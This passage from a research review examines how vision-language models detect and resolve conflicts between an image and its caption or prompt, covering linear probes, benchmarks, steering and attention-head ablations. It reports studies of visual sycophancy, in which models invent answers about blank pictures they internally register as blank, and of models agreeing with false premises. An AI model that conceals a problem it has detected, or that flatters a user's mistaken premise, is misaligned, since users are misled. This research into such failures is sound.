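A model's reports of conflict also need a check for false alarms, but many benchmarks measure only how often the model reports a conflict when there is one. A model that reports a conflict for 35% of conflicting inputs and 30% of agreeing ones has an average accuracy of 52.5% over the two groups, barely better than guessing.

### Why two colours are not enough

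In a world with two colours, x is 1 if the picture shows red and 0 if it shows blue, and y encodes the caption's colour in the same way.

| Picture | Caption | x | y | xy | x + y − 2xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | Red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red | Blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red | Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If x and y are the axes of a graph, the four cases are the corners of a square, with the agreeing cases at one pair of opposite corners and the conflicting cases at the other. No straight line separates the conflicts from the agreements, which is the geometric version of the proof in the methods section. A line can get at most three corners right, for example by flagging every case that contains any red. If the four cases are equally common, that gives an accuracy of 75%.

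This ceiling is still 75% for any number of colours, provided that image and text agree in half the inputs and all colours and pairs are equally common. Any two colours again produce four cases, and a linear rule gets at most three of them right. Averaging over all pairs of colours doesn't change the limit.

Adding the product xy as a third coordinate lets a linear probe separate the cases perfectly. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 on x, y and xy, the probe outputs 1 for conflict and 0 for agreement, as in the last column of the table. This function is called exclusive or, or XOR. A probe that clearly beats 75% on balanced data therefore shows that the network has computed something like a product. A single MLP neuron can do this by computing max(0, x + y − 1), which equals xy because it is 1 when both colours are red and 0 otherwise.

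### Products without a purpose

If a single neuron is enough to compute such a product, a large network might compute products it never needs. The forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* examines this possibility in text-only models. In the original post's experiment, statements about the locations of cities were prefixed with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half of the statements contained the word "not". A linear probe on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for that combination.

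One commenter suggested that it arises from interference. Two features may rely on some of the same attention heads, which have limited attention to divide, so the network writes one feature slightly differently when the other is present. Let u be the direction for the first feature, v the direction for the second, and δ the small change that the second feature causes in the first. The activation is then

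h = x(u + yδ) + yv = xu + yv + xyδ

The product xy now has its own direction, and a probe can find it even if δ is small, as long as δ is consistent. A picture and its caption could interfere in the same way, since image and text tokens compete for attention in the same heads.

The evidence for accidental XORs is mixed. When the author shuffled the model's weights, the probe no longer beat 75%, so size and nonlinearity alone do not produce the effect. Another commenter ran a similar test on a different model, combining the name with the sentiment of a product review. Probes for the two separate features scored above 90%, but the XOR probe reached only 75%, which a linear rule can achieve using the two features without their product. The author also acknowledged that the original training and test sets were small and not fully independent.

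Even so, a successful conflict probe can't establish on its own that the network compares image and text for a reason. A useful control would be a second probe for an arbitrary combination, such as whether exactly one of "the picture is red" and "the caption begins with 'A photo'" is true. If it scored as well as the conflict probe, there would be no evidence that the network represents conflict differently from arbitrary combinations. Testing on new colours also helps, because an accidental product of red and blue has its own direction δ, which there is little reason to expect green and purple to share. A probe that transfers to unseen colours has probably found a more general signal.

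### Probes for a mismatched caption

Nguyen and colleagues tested for conflict detection with their coloured shapes. They combined each of the 40 pairings of shape and colour with seven false captions, and varied the shape's size and position to produce 20 pictures for each combination. They chose the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision from the three models they tried because its answers were divided most evenly between image and caption. The probes were logistic regressions with a lasso penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and took the activations at the last token position as input.

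Three design choices kept the probe from relying on shortcuts. The colours in the test set never appeared in the training set, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising colours. The examples without a conflict included captions with a matching colour as well as captions with no colour, so the probe couldn't rely on the presence of a colour word. Other examples without a conflict had a caption that gave a different colour to a different shape, so the probe couldn't simply count colours.

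From layer 10 onwards, probes on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs all distinguished conflict from no conflict with high accuracy. In the last few layers, accuracy fell for the attention outputs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that late attention may have switched to determining the answer. The drop in linear probe accuracy could also mean that these layers no longer write the signal because the residual stream already carries it.

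Some captions described a different shape from the one in the picture. A caption about a red square does not fit a picture of a blue circle, but the probe had to label the pair as no conflict because the caption does not mention the circle's colour. The signal therefore seems to concern the fact in question rather than a general mismatch between picture and caption. Transfer to new colours is evidence that the result is not purely accidental. But the experiment used one model and very simple pictures, and the researchers say that the probe does not show whether the signal influences the answer.

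Hua and colleagues found a similar signal in photographs. In four models of about 7 billion parameters each, they trained content probes to recover the object in the picture and the object in the caption, and consistency probes to tell whether the two matched. On Pascal VOC, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes, both content probes were highly accurate after the early layers, whichever source the prompt asked about. The consistency probe's accuracy rose steadily through the network, approaching 1.0 in the last layers. It always peaked later than the content probes, which fits a network that first encodes the two objects and then compares them.

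Hua and colleagues also checked that the consistency probes had not just learned particular pairs. They divided the classes into three groups, trained the probes on two and tested them on the third. In the middle layers, accuracy on the unseen classes matched accuracy on the familiar ones, and it fell only slightly towards the final layers. Mixed pairs, with one familiar class and one unseen, were harder. All of these pairs are mismatched, so the probe's 0% accuracy in the earliest layers means it labelled every one consistent. Hua and colleagues suspect that the unusual make-up of this test caused the errors. The result also suggests that the early-layer probes had not learned consistency at all.

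The late peak may reflect uncertainty about the next word rather than a comparison of image and text. Near the top of the network, the last position encodes the word the model is about to produce. A conflicting pair supports two words instead of one, and a probe could pick up the resulting uncertainty. This would fit Nguyen and colleagues' finding that their probe gave its strongest signal when the model was undecided. A good test would be to make the model uncertain with a blurred but correctly captioned picture, since a real conflict signal should stay low.

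Whatever signal the consistency probes detect, it does not prevent errors. The probes scored nearly 1.0 on every dataset except the one about bird colours. They did so even on CIFAR-10, where Qwen2.5-VL usually failed to name the object in the picture.

### Conflict signals during written reasoning

Tang and colleagues looked for conflict while three reasoning models wrote out their reasoning. At each token, a probe predicted either no conflict or one of the three kinds of conflict described earlier. The signal was strongest in layers 15 to 22 of the two 7-billion-parameter models and in deeper layers of the third, an 11-billion-parameter model.

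The probe made many errors on individual tokens. In the illustrated analysis, it correctly classified 88.7% of the tokens without a conflict but missed 46.6% of those with one. For conflicts between image and stored knowledge, it missed 67.1%. Scores rose when the researchers took the probe's highest value within each annotated stretch of text, giving AUCs of 93% to 99%. This is less helpful in practice, because a monitor wouldn't have the start and end of each stretch in advance.

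Tang and colleagues conclude that conflict is linearly encoded, since a nonlinear probe did little better than a linear one by this measure. But on single tokens, the nonlinear probe was clearly better at recognising the absence of conflict, with AUCs of about 96% against 82% to 89% for the linear probe. This would be expected if the activations contain only part of the comparison and the nonlinear probe computes the rest.

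The probe's accuracy in classifying the type of conflict is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each example contained only one type, so the probe could often have distinguished the types by the kind of task. Because the labels depend on the generated text, some labeled tokens may only mark passages in which the model writes about a discrepancy. The signal at those tokens would then follow the model's words instead of preceding them.

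### Whether models say that something is wrong

Judging whether a sentence fits a picture is an old task. *CAER* (2026) traces it to visual entailment, in which a system labels a sentence as supported by the picture, contradicted by it, or neither. Recent benchmarks test whether general-purpose models notice contradictions in more realistic material.

*Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)* (Yan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) planted one error in each of 534 web pages, slides and posters. An error might be a brand name that contradicts the rest of a product page. The models had to identify the element or pair of elements at fault, first in their own words and then by choosing from a list of descriptions.

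| Model | In its own words | From a list |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51.4% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.6% | 22.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.2% | 15.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | 14.2% | 4.3% |

These scores measure more than detection, because a model may notice that a page is inconsistent and still name the wrong element. Accuracy fell sharply as pages became more crowded. Many of the errors lie between two texts, between two images or within a single element, so the benchmark does not test only image against text. Errors between two images were the easiest, followed by those between image and text, and those within one element were the hardest. The lead of o1 may be slightly inflated, because o1 proposed the errors. Asking the models to reason step by step, or adding numbered marks to the picture, helped only marginally.

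*CLASH* (2025) includes "conflict" as an option in multiple-choice questions. On contradictory examples, InternVL 1.5 chose "conflict" 17% of the time, the text's answer 54% of the time and the image's answer 26% of the time. Phi-3-Vision chose "conflict" in about 1% of cases. In a test that also included examples where the image and text agreed, Phi-3-Vision was right on 89% of those and 1% of the contradictory ones under loose answer matching. It could evidently answer this kind of question but almost never selected "conflict".

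*The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) paired clinical notes with the wrong medical image. Claude 3.5 detected 35.0% of the mismatches, Llama-3.2-Vision 15.3%, GPT-4o 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1.0%. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) adds misleading text to photographs of places. When asked whether the text was consistent with the scene, Gemini-2.5-Flash flagged 35.2% of the altered pictures and GPT-4o-mini 13.9%. Another benchmark, *GAVEL* (2026), requires a model to explain the mismatch and mark where it is in the picture, so the model is less likely to succeed by guessing. All the models whose scores are given here date from 2024 or 2025, so current frontier systems may do much better.

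### Not asked, or not able

A model that rarely reports conflicts may be unable to compare the image and text, or it may treat the user's question as the only thing to answer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tests these explanations with tasks that contain something missing, ambiguous, contradictory or impossible, which the prompt does not mention. The strongest proprietary models pointed out fewer than 40% of these problems, and most open models fewer than 20%. When the prompt asked about the problem explicitly, accuracy was high, and simple changes to the prompt recovered much of the lost performance. So for at least some of these problems, the models could recognize the problem but did not report it unprompted.

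In *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) found that models detect conflicts between an image and a text less often than conflicts between two texts or two images, and that prompting does not close the gap. Starting from 500 questions about photographs, they created matched conflicts between two descriptions, between two images, and between an image and a description. They counted how often a model's reply mentioned the conflict. The rate was as high as 90% when both sources were of the same kind and as low as 3% when they were not. These extremes come from different tests, and the largest drop the researchers report is 65%. Instructing the models to report any conflict raised the rates, as did asking directly whether the sources gave the same answer, but conflicts between image and text remained the hardest to detect.

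Because the models handled two conflicting images about as well as two conflicting texts, poor vision is not the main explanation. Wu and colleagues blame an imbalance in attention. In LLaVA-NeXT, text contributed more than the image to the outputs of the attention heads. They tested this by adding a constant ε to the attention scores of the weaker source, which changes the weights to

w′ = softmax(log w + ε · 1_C)

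where w is the vector of original weights, and 1_C is 1 at the positions of that source and 0 elsewhere. If the image had 20% of a head's attention, setting ε to 1 would raise its share to about 40%. This increased the rate of reported conflicts by up to 18 percentage points when the prompt asked about them outright.

The experiment shows that reports depend on how much attention the image gets. It is less clear that detection improved, because the rate counts only inputs that contain a conflict. In a yes-or-no test, any change that makes a model more likely to answer "no, they differ" would also raise that rate. Running the same intervention on image-text pairs that agree would settle whether detection improved.

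### When the activations know more than the answer

The probes for mismatched captions score close to 100%, while models' reports of conflict are often below 40%. These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and materials, and because the probes were trained on labelled examples of conflict, whereas the models had to interpret a prompt. The gap therefore doesn't establish that models detect most conflicts but don't report them. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same inputs and give the model some labelled examples as well.

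*To See or To Please* (2026) replaces pictures with blank ones and tests nine open-weight models on a total of 9,000 model-example pairs. A linear probe separated blank from real pictures with at least 99% accuracy at every layer. Blanking the picture also made the models assign a higher probability to statements such as "the image is black". Yet in 28.1% of the pairs, the model made up an answer to the question about the picture even though the blank had affected its output probabilities.

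The paper calls this visual sycophancy. The signal affected the output in these cases, but the model did not report the problem or decline to answer. However, a blank picture is much easier to recognise than a false caption, because the probe needs only the image and there is no XOR to compute. The result shows that a model can fail to mention a problem that is clearly detectable in its activations, but not how often this happens with real conflicts.

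### Changing the signal

If the model uses a conflict signal, changing that signal should change its behaviour. Tang and colleagues used their probe to guide the choice of each next word. For the most likely candidates, they adjusted the probabilities as follows:

p̃(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(α P(w))

Here p(w) is the word's original probability, P(w) is the probe's estimate that choosing w would lead to a state without conflict, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. When image and text conflicted, the share of reasoning in conflict fell from 0.10 to 0.02 in R1-Onevision and from 0.10 to 0.04 in Ocean-R1, and stayed at 0.03 in Llama-3.2V. If the same probe measured these shares, part of the improvement is circular. A separate language model judged the finished text and found about 30% fewer obvious errors, which is better evidence of a real benefit.

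Adding a learned direction to the activations worked less well. In R1-Onevision, it lowered the share for image-text conflicts from 0.10 to 0.07 but raised the share for conflicts between text and stored knowledge from 0.15 to 0.20. Neither method makes the output mention the conflict to the user, and an output that avoids conflict may just follow one source throughout.

Steering can also change which source a model prefers without improving detection. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) steers a model with the difference between its activations for text-following and image-following answers, which shifts the balance between the sources whether or not the model has detected a conflict. With one order of the inputs, the model's preference for the image went from 77.8% without steering to 80.6% at a strength of 1 and 65.0% at a strength of 3. Reducing the preference for the image in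 one order could increase the preference for text in the other.

*Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) adds a condition that applies the steering only after a conflict is detected. In tests on Qwen3-VL-8B with mostly agreeing inputs, this kept most of the benefit of having two agreeing sources and increased the trusted source's influence when they conflicted. A decodable signal can therefore be useful to a developer even if the model doesn't use it.

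None of these experiments isolates a conflict direction. To do so, researchers would add the direction to inputs whose image and caption agree, and check whether the model starts reporting a mismatch. They would also remove it from conflicting inputs, and check whether the model stops reporting a mismatch but still reads both colours correctly. The evidence that VLMs use the conflict signal is therefore much weaker than the evidence that researchers can decode it.

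### Agreeing with statements that the image contradicts

Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, claims to have located where models' failure to reject false statements arises. In the test, a model receives a picture and a statement and must answer only "TRUE" or "FALSE". The spatial consistency score is the share of examples in which the model's answer changes when the statement is reversed, for instance from "left of" to "right of". The incorrect agreement rate is the share of absurd statements that the model calls true.

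| Model | Spatial consistency (95% interval) | Incorrect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.2% (0.2–6.4%) | 78% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | 3.1% (0.9–9.9%) | 75% |
| CLIP | 57.1% (44.1–69.4%) | 12% |
| SigLIP | 68.2% (55.6–78.9%) | 8% |

The intervals are wide, probably because the samples are small. LLaVA's interval is what would result if the answer changed in one example out of 84. Still, the two generative models clearly accept far too many false statements, and rewording the prompt did not reliably help.

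The comparison with CLIP and SigLIP is less convincing. These models only score how well a text matches an image, and Thube counted the higher-scoring of two texts as the model's choice. A model that must choose between two opposite statements cannot agree with both, so the test cannot show whether it has the same bias. CLIP's interval also includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Thube attributes the bias to instruction tuning that rewards agreeableness, but testing that would require comparing the same model before and after tuning.

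Thube ran 420 patching trials to locate where LLaVA fails to reject absurd statements. Each trial paired one picture with two absurd statements, one that the model correctly rejected and one that it accepted. Copying activations from the run with the rejected statement into the run with the accepted one changed the answer to "FALSE" in about 23% of trials. Patching attention layers had more effect than patching MLPs, and only a few heads in each layer mattered.

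The source run had already reached the answer "FALSE", so the copied activations could carry that answer, or the content of a statement that the model rejects more easily. Either would flip the answer without repairing how the model compares picture and text. Thube reports that the effects survive controls with randomly chosen source runs, but shows the detailed comparison only for CLIP. A source run that answers "FALSE" for an unrelated reason, such as a false sum, is needed as a control. If it flipped as many answers, the patches would be transferring only the answer "FALSE".

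Thube's description of where the largest effects occur is also doubtful. Thube places them in "mid-to-late cross-attention layers" and names layers 7 and 8. But these layers are early in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32, and the model has no cross-attention layers because it processes image and text tokens in a single sequence.

The tests therefore show that LLaVA often fails to report a contradiction, but they don't show whether it detected one. Running a conflict probe on the statements it wrongly accepted would help show whether the conflict signal is missing or is present but unused.

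## Choosing between an image and a contradicting caption or prompt

A model can answer without detecting that the image and text disagree, so the components that determine which one it follows may differ from those that signal a conflict. Researchers have searched for the components that determine this choice by scaling, removing or replacing parts of the network and checking whether the answer then follows the image or the text.

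Hua and colleagues used prompts that told the model whether to report the image or the caption. They tested four collections of labelled photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet100 and Pascal VOC) and CUB-Color, which contains birds with one main colour. Each picture came with a caption naming a randomly chosen wrong class, and the prompt listed five possible answers, including the class in the image and the class in the caption.

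In almost every test, the four models were less accurate when given both an image and a caption than when given only the source they were asked about. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, which favour the image, lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption than when asked about the image.

### Which source stands out in the activations

Linear probes could recover both classes from the activations, so Hua and colleagues asked which class stood out more. They used k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into groups of near neighbours without using any labels, and set the number of clusters equal to the number of classes. They then compared the clusters with the true classes using the V-measure:

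V = 2hc / (h + c)

Here h is homogeneity, which is 1 when each cluster contains only one class, and c is completeness, which is 1 when all the examples of a class are in the same cluster. The researchers calculated V once for the image classes and once for the caption classes, then subtracted the value for the misleading source from the value for the requested source.

Suppose there are three classes (dog, cat and horse) and all six mismatched pairs are equally common. If the clusters match the image classes perfectly, V is 1 for the image classes but still 0.37 for the caption classes, because a picture of a dog rules out the caption "dog". The difference is 0.63 when the prompt asks about the image and −0.63 when it asks about the caption. With the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, V for the caption classes would be only about 0.02.

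Across all combinations of model, dataset and requested source, this difference had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. But the researchers calculated the correlation from the last layer, whose activations directly determine the answer. If a model keeps answering with the caption's class, its final activations will probably group by caption class as well. The correlation therefore shows that the activations match the answer, as expected, but doesn't show that the clustering caused the answer.

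In the middle and later layers of Qwen2.5-VL, the clusters followed the captions on CIFAR-100, where the model usually failed to report what the image showed, whichever source the prompt requested. But on Pascal VOC, where the model did well, they followed the requested source. The model can evidently reorganise its activations in response to the question, but it does so only on some datasets.

### Heads for the image, the caption and the request

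To find out what reorganises the activations, Hua and colleagues scaled the output of one attention head at a time at the last token position of Qwen2.5-VL. They tested 21 values of the scaling factor α, from −10 to 10, on 100 mismatched image-caption pairs from Pascal VOC. Each pair had one question about the image and one about the caption.

They sorted the heads by how the answers changed as α rose. Raising α for an image promotion head increases image answers regardless of the question, and raising it for a caption promotion head increases caption answers. For a router head, it increases answers from whichever source the prompt specifies. The researchers also required one kind of answer to fall as the other rose, which excludes heads that merely damage the output. Many of the curves were noisy, so they reported only the heads with the clearest trends or the largest improvements.

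They then tested one head of each type on all five datasets with α set to 10. The router was head 14 in layer 11, the image head was head 26 in layer 19, and the caption head was head 26 in layer 13. These are the accuracies for three of the datasets:

| Question | Original | Router × 10 | Image head × 10 | Caption head × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, image | 91.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 73.5% |
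| Pascal VOC, caption | 86.0% | 92.3% | 55.0% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, image | 34.5% | 44.5% | 47.5% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10, caption | 98.3% | 98.1% | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| CUB-Color, image | 59.4% | 60.8% | 63.1% | 40.3% |
| CUB-Color, caption | 78.1% | 73.2% | 43.5% | 95.6% |

The image and caption heads behaved as expected on every dataset. Scaling the image head lowered accuracy on Pascal VOC captions by 31 points but improved accuracy on the images, so general damage to the model can't explain the effect.

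The evidence for the router is weaker. Pascal VOC, where it improved accuracy, is the dataset that the researchers used to find it. Of the other four datasets, only ImageNet100 showed gains on both questions, from 88.3% to 91.3% for images and from 86.6% to 88.3% for captions. On the two CIFAR datasets, image accuracy rose by 9 or 10 points and caption accuracy fell slightly, which a weak image head could also produce. Caption accuracy there was already about 98%, however, so it could not have risen much. On CUB-Color, the router made caption answers worse. Hua and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model has difficulty with the bird pictures, but that doesn't readily explain a loss on the caption question.

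Scaling by 10 is also weak evidence of how much these heads normally matter. Suppose the caption's answer leads by 0.8 logits, and a head contributes 0.1 to the image's answer. If later layers pass the change on unaltered, multiplying the head's output by 10 adds another 0.9, and the image's answer wins by 0.1. Removing the head would widen the caption's lead to 0.9 without changing the answer. The experiment therefore identifies heads that can change the answer when amplified, but an ordinary answer may depend on many other heads. Even with the router amplified, Qwen2.5-VL reported fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

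Cluster clarity and accuracy rose or fell together in most cases. When the prompt asked for the Pascal VOC caption, amplifying the image head lowered the V-measure difference from 0.50 to 0.23. On CUB-Color captions, the router raised the difference by 0.05 while accuracy fell by 4.9 points, so clearer clusters do not guarantee better answers.

### False numbers in the prompt

Users rarely ask a model to report a caption. They more often make a mistake about the image in passing, which the model may detect or repeat. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies this with object counts. The researchers asked LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B how many objects were in a picture. For each model, they kept the pictures it counted correctly, then asked it to describe one to five more objects than there were, for example "Describe the 4 waterlilies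 in the image" when there were three.

With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count but followed the prompt in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when the prompt was wrong by one. With more than four objects, they followed the prompt in up to 80% or 90% of cases, and the size of the prompt's error hardly mattered. For example, a model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

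The models were also less confident in the true count when there were more objects. This fits the cue-combination rule, under which the same false text has more influence when the image evidence is weak. Across individual examples, the models' baseline probabilities correlated moderately with their tendency to follow the prompt in Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37), but only weakly in LLaVA-OneVision (0.10).

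The researchers then removed attention heads one at a time by mean ablation and ranked them by how often their removal changed the answer from the prompt's number to the true count. Next they removed the top-ranked heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Response to a false number | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
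|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats it, original model | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Repeats it, random heads removed | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Repeats it, selected heads removed | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gives the true count, original model | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Gives the true count, random heads removed | 48.5% | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| Gives the true count, selected heads removed | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

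These effects are large for so few heads, and the control shows that they depend on which heads the researchers remove. Accuracy on ordinary counting questions changed by less than a point in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro and rose by 4.4 points in LLaVA-OneVision. Accuracy on two general benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points. The models could still repeat a true sentence when asked, although Qwen2-VL's success rate fell from 100% to 96%.

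The same heads mattered for colour. When the prompt named a false colour, as in "Describe the purple banana", removing the heads cut the share of responses that repeated it from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. The researchers had selected the heads for their effect on counting, so this is a good test of whether their role is more general. Some of the drop came from responses that mentioned no colour, which made up 10% to 16% of the total after the heads were removed. The share naming the right colour rose to 79%, 70% and 45%, respectively.

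### Copying before choosing

The two most influential heads in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL were heads 3 and 6 in layer 0, the first layer of the language model. The most influential head in Janus-Pro was also in layer 0. Half of the top ten heads were the same in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which use different image encoders but the same language model, Qwen2. Two random sets of ten would almost never overlap that much. The researchers therefore conclude that these heads mostly existed in the language model before anyone connected it to an image encoder.

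A head in layer 0 works with activations that no earlier layer of the language model has processed. It can copy a number from one word to another, but it is unlikely to weigh that number against a count of the objects in the picture. Removing the head may only weaken the text evidence before later layers use it. In that case, the model gives the true count because the evidence for the conflicting number has been weakened, and the components that normally choose between the two remain unidentified.

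The heads seem to carry numbers from the prompt whether or not those numbers are correct. When the prompt gave the right count, removing the heads still changed the probability of repeating it. In Qwen2-VL, the probability of the written-out word fell by 32.6%, while that of the digit rose by 13.6%. In LLaVA-OneVision, the probability of the word fell by 18%.

The researchers also looked at the form of the answers, because a digit in the reply is a sign of copying from the prompt. When the prompt gave a false number, ablation reduced the share of responses containing a digit from 44% to 3% in Janus-Pro and from 28% to 5% in Qwen2-VL. The researchers argue that ablation makes Qwen2-VL copy the prompt's format more often. The colour task supports this, since the share of responses using the prompt's format rose from 40% to 54%, but the drop in digits on the counting task is evidence against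 it.

After ablation, the models also attended more to the image. The largest increase was 12 percentage points, in layer 2 of LLaVA-OneVision, compared with 5 points in Qwen2-VL and 4 in Janus-Pro. This could help explain why LLaVA-OneVision also became better at ordinary counting. The heads' own attention patterns did not differ consistently between copying the prompt and using the image.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, reduce such errors by fine-tuning the model instead. This can be a useful repair, but it does not require knowing where in the network the errors arise.

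### Heads that drive or resist a false premise

The counting study could find only heads that favour the prompt, because it ranked heads by whether removing them corrected an answer. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, looked for heads that favour the image as well as heads that favour the prompt. They applied path patching to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using questions from the dataset by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues that assume the picture contains an object it doesn't.

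For each picture, they ran the model once with the misleading question and once with a neutral version. They measured how far the model favoured the false answer as

A = log p(false answer) − log p(true answer)

and copied the output of one head from the neutral run into the misleading run. The head's score was the average fall in A over 256 examples. If a patch lowers A from 2.0 to 1.5, the head scores 0.5, and the researchers call it a driving head. If the patch raises A to 2.3, the head scores −0.3 and is a resisting head, because the model was less drawn to the false answer with the head's original output.

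Driving and resisting heads both appeared mainly in the middle and later layers of all five models. The driving effect was spread across more heads. On average, the five strongest driving heads accounted for 14% of it, while the five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27% of all resistance. In total, the driving scores were 1.5 times as large as the resisting scores. Jiang and colleagues see this imbalance as one reason why models can accept the false premise.

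The concentration of resistance in a few heads is more informative than the imbalance between the total driving and resisting scores. If the heads' effects simply added up and other components contributed nothing, the driving scores minus the resisting scores would equal the overall rise in A caused by the misleading question. The driving scores would then exceed the resisting scores for any misleading question that shifts the model towards the false answer, even if the model still answered correctly. Qwen2.5-VL showed this imbalance but followed the false premise in only 29% of cases.

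Jiang and colleagues then set the heads' outputs to zero while the models answered 500 new questions. Removing driving heads reduced the rate of false answers in every model, and removing resisting heads increased it. When they removed equal numbers of both, the rate was between those two rates and often near or above the original. Removing random heads had little effect. This control was weaker than the one in the counting study, because the random heads came from the whole network rather than from the same layers.

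Driving heads identified in cases of missing objects also contributed to false answers in cases with other false premises. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing these heads lowered the rate of false answers from 44% to 22% for missing objects and from 65% to 33% for false attributes. In Qwen2.5-VL, the rates fell less, from 29% to 23% for missing objects and from 55% to 48% for false attributes.

Removing these heads all the time also hurts answers to ordinary questions, so Jiang and colleagues built a version that removes them only when a probe detects a conflict. In Qwen3-VL, this lowered the rate of false answers from 30.5% to 26.4% and left accuracy on neutral questions unchanged. In InternVL3, the rate fell from 69.0% to 46.8%, but accuracy on neutral questions dropped from 73.5% to 68.8%. The probe may have detected conflicts where there were none, or InternVL3 may also rely on these heads for other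 tasks.

A single head can carry both image and text evidence, so removing it can lose both. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) therefore estimates two effects for each head, one through what it reads from the image and one through what it reads from the text. If the two effects push the answer in the same direction, the method leaves the head alone. If they push in opposite directions, it suppresses only the text contribution. In a single overall score for the head, an image effect of +0.4 and a text effect of −0.4 would cancel out.

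### MLPs at the point of commitment

The experiments above changed only attention heads. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, a 2026 workshop paper, instead attributes much of the choice between image and text to the MLP sublayers. It introduces CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled dataset of images paired with statements that contradict them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of cases, while Qwen2.5-VL did so in 80.7%.

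Patching showed that image evidence enters through the connector, which the design of these models guarantees. The logit lens then suggested that LLaVA's answer is settled in the middle layers, while Qwen's switches abruptly in the late layers. Replacing the MLP outputs in these regions flipped 73.3% of Qwen's text-following answers and 23.4% of LLaVA's. The researchers conclude that the choice between image and text depends on a concentrated set of layers in Qwen and is more distributed in LLaVA.

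These percentages apply to very different groups. If every answer that did not follow the image followed the text, Qwen would give 193 text-following answers in 1,000 conflicts and LLaVA would give 908. The interventions would then flip about 141 answers in Qwen and 212 in LLaVA. Qwen usually follows the image, so many of its text-following answers may be close calls that any moderate intervention would reverse. In many of LLaVA's, the text answer's logit was probably much higher than the image answer's. Comparing examples with similar gaps between the two logits would show whether the models really differ in how concentrated the choice is.

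The paper describes the MLP as necessary but not sufficient. It reinforces the text's answer only when conflicting text is present, so the researchers compare it to an amplifier rather than a switch. "Necessary" is a strong word for LLaVA, because more than three quarters of its text-following answers remained after the replacement. The amplifier description is plausible for both models, since an MLP at the last token position can only use information that attention has already moved there.

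The layer at which a model commits to the image or the text is also uncertain. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) describes text overriding the image in the late layers of models from the same LLaVA generation. Its dataset pairs each of 5,969 visual questions with one passage that agrees with the picture and one that contradicts it. The analysis covers only the questions that a model answered correctly in all five trials with the agreeing passage. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the intermediate predictions changed sharply at similar depths whether or not there was a conflict. They moved towards the image when the passage agreed with it, and towards the text when the model went on to give the false answer.

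LLaVA could show a late override on some inputs and a commitment in the middle of the network on others. The two descriptions could also reflect different definitions of when a model has made its choice, since an intermediate prediction can favour the image for several layers by a margin too small to count as a commitment.

### When the text only suggests an answer

Text can influence a model without stating anything false. In an example from *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. The sentence fits either sport, but a language model is more likely to write "volleyball".

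Fang and colleagues divided the task into four stages. They tested the first by asking whether the picture shows soccer, the second by asking whether the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball, and the third by asking the same question with the sports swapped. The fourth stage is the completion itself. They compared cases in which the model used the picture to correct a wrong guess based on text alone with cases in which it kept that guess.

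In Gemma 3 4B, scores at the first two stages were similar whether or not the picture corrected the guess: 98.7% and 94.4% when it did, and 92.9% and 87.5% when it did not. At the third stage, the score was 59.8% when the picture corrected the guess and 16.1% when it did not. Across four models, the gap averaged about 34 points at the third stage and about 10 at each of the others. The researchers conclude that models often fail because they don't reject the misleading alternative.

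These scores are harder to interpret because the right answer is always "yes" in the first two stages and always "no" in the third. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100%, 100% and 0%, so a tendency to agree could produce much of the drop at the third stage. That tendency alone would not explain why the score is so much lower when the model kept its wrong guess.

Fang and colleagues also measured how strongly the text alone favoured the wrong word:

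p = P(wrong guess) / [P(wrong guess) + P(correct word)]

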